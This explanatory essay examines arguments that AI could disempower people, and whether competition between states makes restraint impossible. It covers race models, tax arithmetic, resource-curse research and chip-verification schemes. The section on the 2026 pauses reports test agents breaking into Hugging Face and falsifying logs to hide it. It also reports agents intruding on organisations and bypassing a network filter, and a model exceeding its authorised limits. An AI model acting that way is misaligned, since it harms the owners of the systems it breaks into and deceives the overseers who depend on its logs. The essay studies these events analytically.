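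Culture depends on living people to pass beliefs on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it usually spreads poorly. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this check will weaken if AI systems write most of the news, make most of the entertainment and keep many people company. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention or suit the AI systems, even if they harm people. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because nobody has a good measure of who controls a culture.

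The state stops depending on people when it gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI in its offices, police and army. A strike would then do the government little harm, and the government would not need soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but officials would have less to fear from the public, and few citizens could understand laws that AI systems had drafted.

Each loss makes the others worse. AI companies with more money can lobby for lighter rules, and AI-made media can persuade voters that the rules are unnecessary. Lighter rules bring the companies more money. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income is the obvious remedy, but it would make people dependent on the state for their living just when it no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could be permanent, and that people might eventually be unable to afford even food.

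The account assumes that nothing interrupts the process for long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this and a similar scenario, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption the gradual scenarios share. This is a large assumption, because if AI put a tenth of workers out of a job within a few years, the other nine-tenths would still have their jobs and votes, and they might use both to restrict automation.

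### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system that does a junior office employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year. The company using it stops hiring graduates, then lays off its junior staff, and later replaces their managers. A rival that kept its staff would have higher costs. They concede that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this down, and that it would reach small businesses and physical work later.

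Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to governments. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If nearly all its revenue came from AI companies, a school would bring it no financial return. They compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil, and predict that it would neglect its people for the same reason. They expect the "intelligence curse" to be worse than the resource curse, because an oil state still needs some workers and its oil will eventually run out.

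In this account, a small number of people, such as company owners and senior officials, no longer depend on everyone else and keep control at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose control too.

A reader of the essays objected that AI is not much like oil, because the owner of an oil field can collect money from it for decades, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes a related point about how cheaply people were copying DeepSeek's model. If competition keeps AI profits low, a state may have no large, easy income to rely on. Low profits wouldn't restore anyone's job, but they would make the things people buy cheaper.

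### What oil revenue does to governments

Research on the resource curse gives the analogy only partial support. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before oil production began, and found that oil did not promote dictatorship in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over foreign oil companies and started to keep most of the profit.

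Existing institutions seem to matter a great deal. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the usual example, had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its state investment fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

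Autocracies also differ in how much they spend on their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt spend oil money on welfare to keep their people quiet. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is therefore wrong to present Oman and Saudi Arabia as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

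Drago and Laine know of the Omani case but don't find it reassuring. They reply that a ruler who buys off a rebellion can stop paying later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones might make rebellion hopeless.

None of these countries is a full test. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so it still depends on taxpayers. Qatar may be closer, because foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of its workforce and the economy barely needs its citizens' labour. Those citizens are rich but have little say in how the country is run. Qatar could not do without its foreign workers, but they can't vote or form unions. Their position is a problem for both theories, because it means being needed doesn't give people power unless the law lets them use it.

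### What could a state tax instead of wages?

An invented example shows how much a state would have to change its taxes. Suppose a country's total income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 17.5%, which raises 25, about the same share of income as in the United States. In the table, total income stays at 100 while labour's share falls.

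| Labour's share of income | Revenue at the old rates | Capital tax rate needed to raise 25 | Rate needed to also replace half of lost wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25.0 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 21.3 | 22.9% | 44.3% |
| 10% | 18.8 | 24.4% | 52.2% |

Revenue falls because the government taxes capital more lightly than wages. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most OECD countries do the same, so growth from AI may bring in less revenue than their governments expect.

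Keeping the old services going would take a capital tax of about 24%, not much more than many countries already charge companies. Supporting the people who had lost their wages would take more than 50%. Growth could greatly reduce the tax rate needed. If AI doubled total income while labour's share fell to 10%, a capital tax of about 22% would pay for the old services and replace half of the lost wages.

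Raising taxes on wages can't solve the problem. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of total output:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the amount people work responds to their take-home pay. If ε = 0.5, a 10% rise in take-home pay makes people work about 5% more. At that ε, the most a tax on wages could raise is 46% of output when s = 0.6 and under 10% when s = 0.1. Once s drops below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise the 25% of output that the United States now collects.

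Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption, because a steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving and investment. They calculate that the rate would have to be about 37.5% to raise all current American revenue. The tax also has an advantage when capital can move elsewhere, because customers stay where they are.

A tax on compute has a narrow base, though it sounds simpler. If businesses in the example spent 10 on compute, the tax would have to be over 60% to fill the gap of 6.25 that opens when labour's share falls to 10%, even if they kept buying as much as before. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing compute or AI services that businesses use to make other things, at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They would instead tax AI services sold to final consumers.

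If AI systems came to use most of the economy's output themselves, a tax on human consumption would miss most of that output. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly in that case. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate equals people's discount rate, which is how much less they value getting something a year later. Economists often put the discount rate at around 4%.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, considers such plans premature. Its *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) objects that taxes on compute or tokens make useful technology more expensive to adopt, and reports a model in which labour's share would have to drop from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell below its earlier level. This is plausible, since at the tax rates in the example such a drop would cost the government about 2.5% of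 its revenue, which a good year's growth would replace. But the disempowerment argument is about who pays the taxes, which can change even while revenue rises.

In the example, capital provides 28% of the revenue at first, but has to provide 88% when labour's share falls to 10%. A company with hardly any employees can't threaten a government with unemployment, so it would lose the kind of power Lindblom described. But if a handful of AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, their threats to leave would frighten its government more than any employer's threats do now.

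### Who would own the capital?

People who lose their wages could live on income from capital, as many pensioners do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection to Kulveit and colleagues, but adds that only a small fraction of people would own assets by default. That qualification is important because the poorer half of American households owns about 1% of the country's shares.

One of the paper's authors has replied that even people with savings might lose out. An ordinary index fund could miss the companies that mattered most in a rapidly changing economy, and property rights are less secure than people in Britain or the United States tend to assume. Those rights depend on courts and police, as Pistor argues, so a state that no longer needed small shareholders might not protect their property. But the same laws protect billionaires' shares, so billionaires would have good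 reason to defend them.

Another critic expects shareholders and directors to use their votes to keep control of the companies they own. Some people would then remain in charge, as long as the AI systems do what their owners want. This would be a reason to doubt that capital will become independent of everyone, but it would give little reassurance to people who own nothing.

A state can also own capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood suggest using sovereign wealth funds, which hold investments for the public, or giving every citizen a stake in AI companies. Shareholders receive dividends wherever the company operates, so a small country could benefit from American AI companies that it has little power to tax. The payments would still depend on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's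 supreme court upheld his decision.

### Would votes still count?

Voting doesn't depend on having a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment partly by noting that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence that voters without jobs can still influence governments. Most no longer work, yet British governments have long promised to raise the state pension each year by at least as much as prices or wages.

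Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes alone are enough if the state no longer depends on its people as workers and soldiers. A government that ignored an election result today would need officials, police and soldiers to go along with it. With automated offices and weapons, it would need far fewer of them. British pensioners have never had to rely on votes alone, because their country still needs its workers and soldiers, so their success doesn't show whether votes would be enough in a country that didn't.

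Marginal Revolution's post raises a more basic doubt about whether people were ever in control. Nobody chose the Industrial Revolution, and few people could have stopped it. But Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that economies and states couldn't run without people, and so have had to keep them fed, trained and fairly cooperative.

### Is labour losing its place yet?

The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. The gap was still there in 2026, but there has been no widespread loss of jobs.

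The pattern among young workers matches what Drago and Laine predict for the first stage, when companies stop hiring for entry-level jobs, but it would look much the same if the change stopped there. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, argues that displaced workers will find other jobs, as they have after earlier inventions. That forecast is reasonable if AI leaves many tasks that people do better or more cheaply. The theories of disempowerment concern an AI that leaves very few such tasks, and past labour markets offer little evidence about that case.

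### Land's mechanism without his conclusion

Land also expects capital to stop needing people. Both later accounts also describe competition as pushing everyone towards this outcome, but they treat it as a harm that people can prevent, while Land welcomes it. Drago and Laine explicitly reject the idea that it is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, though they don't claim to have a complete plan.

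Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing. They also suggest limits on AI's role in important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and faster ways for citizens to take part in government. Drago and Laine propose defending against AI catastrophes without centralising power, giving as many people as possible AI that makes them more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions.

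Their hope for AI that helps workers conflicts with their own story about the office. If companies that keep people on lose to those that replace them, better tools for workers will save jobs only where a person with the tool outperforms the AI alone. Elsewhere, legislators would have to make replacement more expensive or share out the proceeds. *Position* argues for taxing AI use early, while governments still have an incentive to look after workers. By its own reasoning, though, such a tax would make the state more dependent on AI revenue. Whether citizens benefited would then depend on what else legislators had secured by then, such as a public shareholding or a legal right to a share of the money.

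## Does competition between states make restraint impossible?

Even if no AI company could leave its country, its government might still refuse to restrain it. An American president who slowed OpenAI and Anthropic would fear that Chinese developers would overtake them, and China's leaders have the same fear about American developers. Each government might then let its companies race, although both would be safer if neither did. This is probably the strongest argument left for the inevitability thesis, because it holds even if capital can't move.

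### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the argument a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

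A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. That would give the follower a payoff of almost s − d, while accepting defeat gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s is greater than d/e, so the leader can't afford more safety than

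s = d/e

or full safety, if d is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses s = 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows s = 0.5.

If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity (e) is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 42%. If capabilities instead range from 0 to 4, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the chance is 23% even between bitter enemies.

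Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the first example, the risk falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, because teams that know they are almost level cut safety to almost nothing. This is a problem for proposals that rivals open their laboratories to each other. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so the result doesn't show what would happen if rivals used inspections to check that an agreement was being kept.

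### When restraint is stable

A smaller example shows what a promise requires. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their developers or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

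Now suppose A and B agree not to race, and q is the chance that B discovers A cheating early enough to start racing too. If A cheats, its expected payoff is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4, or 4 − 3q. Keeping the agreement gives it 3, so A has no reason to cheat if q is at least a third. If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 4, q would have to be at least about 78%. The more decisive a government thinks advanced AI will be, the more reliable verification has to be.

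The payoff of 4 also assumes that a state can ignore safety and still enjoy its victory. Katja Grace questioned this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), because an AI disaster could kill the people who won the race. If racing while the other state holds back is worth only 2, each state prefers restraint to cheating as long as it expects the other to hold back. Each would still race if it expected the other to, so the two governments need to reassure each other.

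A large lead helps in a different way. If A is ten months ahead and a safety rule delays it by three, it can keep the rule and stay ahead whatever B does. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

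### Does deregulation buy a lead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. This belief, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", depends on three assumptions: that the speed gained by deregulating produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that a faster country is safer.

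His main evidence against the first is that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country gives up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. He argues against the second that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that environmental standards gave rise to Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. That seems to give the standards too much credit, since both companies also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries. He answers the third by pointing out that weaker rules can also help hostile states and terrorists obtain dangerous capabilities.

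Abiri also describes how companies use the fear of China. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, partly on the same grounds. Anthropic warned that a shortage of electricity might force American developers to relocate overseas and that authoritarian governments were courting them, but it also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models. Companies can use the same rival to argue for fewer rules, more power stations or tighter chip controls.

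In China, where officials deliberate in private, the evidence is more circumstantial. The government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023. It kept its controls on political content and required security assessments. Abiri sees a dynamic similar to the American one, but the Chinese government evidently gave up the rules it cared about least.

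Chinese models in 2026 support Abiri's view that leads are short. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in the company's own tests, and Epoch AI estimates that open models, many of them Chinese, are several months behind. But a short lead gives a government less room to slow down for safety. In Armstrong's model, the leader takes the greatest risks when its rival is close behind. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the case for deregulation, but it doesn't make it safe for one country to slow down alone.

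How much a safety rule shrinks the American lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows progress itself. If testing holds back every American release by one month, a six-month lead becomes a five-month lead and stays there. A rule that slows American progress by 10% sets it back about 1.2 months a year. If Chinese developers kept advancing at the speed both countries had before the rule, they would need five years to close a six-month gap. Politicians who talk about losing the race probably overestimate how much many safety rules would shrink the lead, but not how much a long pause would.

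### Technologies that people did restrain

Grace's essay also lists technologies that people have slowed or largely avoided despite their value, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human genetic engineering. In another of her examples, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about half a million people a year worldwide. Her list is good evidence, at least over a few decades, against the Mechanize essay's claim that profitable technologies arrive whatever people decide. How relevant it is to AI depends on the case.

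The most successful treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, so governments agreed to cut production and later to end it. They restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years but was developing alternatives it could sell.

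Verification worked too, although it took several years. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. This method would not work for AI, because air sampling can't detect a secret training run.

Human cloning has also stayed rare, if it has happened at all. Scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned reproductive cloning. A small clinic could probably hide an attempt. But few people want a clone, and the procedure would put the child at serious risk, so a government that bans it gives up very little.

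A race between states can turn out not to matter, as it did with supersonic airliners. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American one, although supporters warned that foreign manufacturers would take the market. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, and the Soviet Union built its own. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the governments that built these aircraft never recovered the development costs. The United States also banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force when President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The noise and fuel costs that made people oppose supersonic airliners also made them poor investments, so the case is weak evidence that governments can restrain something as lucrative as AI.

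None of these technologies gave much military advantage to a country that broke the rules, but biological weapons did. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme for almost two decades. The United States could accept the risk of being cheated because it had nuclear weapons.

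| Technology | Cost of restraint | Could a country hide a violation? | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Modest, once substitutes existed | For a few years | Little |
| Human cloning | Small | Probably | Little |
| Supersonic airliners | Small, since they lost money | No | Little, as air forces kept their own jets |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Yes, for decades | High |
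| Frontier AI | Very high | Hard for a huge data centre, easy for a copy of the weights | High |

AI combines the difficulties of these cases. It is more profitable than any of them, and governments expect it to matter in war. But the largest training runs need buildings that satellites can see, which makes them easier to find than a Soviet germ laboratory was.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nearly 700 of them took part and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. A simple race model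 wouldn't lead us to expect this response.

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, when it announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Soon afterwards OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits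 in tests, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Reuters.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

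Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised to match it. The race model would predict roughly this, because a company can admit evaluators without losing much speed. A company would give up more by coordinating its pace with competitors. Such coordination may also be illegal without the government's help, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

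In late September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The voluntary White House accord that month did not require anyone to slow down.

### Political constraint or self-interest?

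No government is known to have ordered the pauses, so they are not examples of political constraint in the strict sense. The companies also had commercial reasons to stop. Customers won't trust an agent that attacks other people's computers, and the developer may have to pay for the damage. Stopping for these reasons doesn't show that a company would accept government limits on a product that works properly.

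Politics still affected how much the companies gained by pausing. Federal regulators were already investigating the industry, a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and a company that carried on would have invited a harsher response. The companies would have had less to fear in a country with no courts or critical legislators. Most likely, they acted out of self-interest, and the prospect of political action helped make stopping the safer choice.

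The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition never leaves a developer time to stop. OpenAI delayed a new product while its rivals kept selling theirs. But the first pauses lasted only weeks, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart. We can't infer that either company would accept a year's delay, or that a government would impose one while a foreign rival carried on.

### Washington and Beijing talk

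American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, in New York, the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻. At a White House summit later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November.

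Chinese negotiators apparently wanted that exchange to settle details. 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account, listed the questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Paul Triolo told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably be one trigger for a report. A channel would be useful then because the country under attack might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

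Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. The news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would check that the other complies (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so for now the agreement resembles the biological weapons treaty more than the ozone treaty.

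So the leaders did discuss AI in November, but it is less clear whether the formal dialogue took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report published beforehand, gave the 27th as the dialogue's date.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing over AI and agreeing on its military use. Despite what he had said in September, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

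Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in America's lead in AI made him more willing to talk. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which VOA reports he saw as an obstacle to cooperation. These views are compatible, because a lead can make the country in front more relaxed while giving the country behind a reason to refuse any agreement that would freeze its position. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

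### What international control would need

Belfield suggests modelling such a treaty on nuclear controls. An International AI Agency would share the benefits of AI and check whether countries were following common safety rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The United States and its allies might also train frontier models together in secure facilities instead of leaving the work to competing companies. That would leave fewer competitors, but excluding China might increase the enmity between them.

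To check compliance with the rules, governments would give each advanced chip an identity number and record who owned it. Auditors could then visit data centres at random and count the chips. Between visits, they could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, so a developer wouldn't have to reveal its methods.

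Inspectors would have to work faster than a cheating government could train a model. Suppose a government hid 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. They would need nearly five months for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. Inspections every three months would have a good chance of catching it. But the same chips would need only about 40 hours for the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, which scored about as well as Grok 4. Unless inspectors looked for ever smaller groups of chips as training became more efficient, an agreement would work only temporarily.

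Nuclear inspections had a comparable weakness. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a weapons programme at others. A chip registry would help because inspectors could look for missing chips as well as suspicious buildings. It would have to include the chips China makes for itself, as well as the exports that pass through a few American, Taiwanese and Dutch companies.

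China's own chips also weaken the incentive in Belfield's proposal. Access to American chips is a good reward only for a country that wants to depend on them. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, according to Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne. Beijing might still want a promise that Washington wouldn't cut off supplies again, but such a promise would require Congress and later presidents to give up one of their strongest means of putting pressure on China.

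Theft could defeat even a well-monitored limit on training. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, defines five security levels, the third of which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met that level. If one state obeyed the limit and another stole its best model, the thief would gain the model's capabilities without doing a training run that inspectors could find.

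A full treaty could take decades, but each government could start by regulating its own companies. Triolo told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could reliably warn each other about serious incidents, both would need domestic systems that require large developers to report them. California already requires developers to send such reports to the state. Congress could require them to notify the federal government too, without waiting for Beijing to act.
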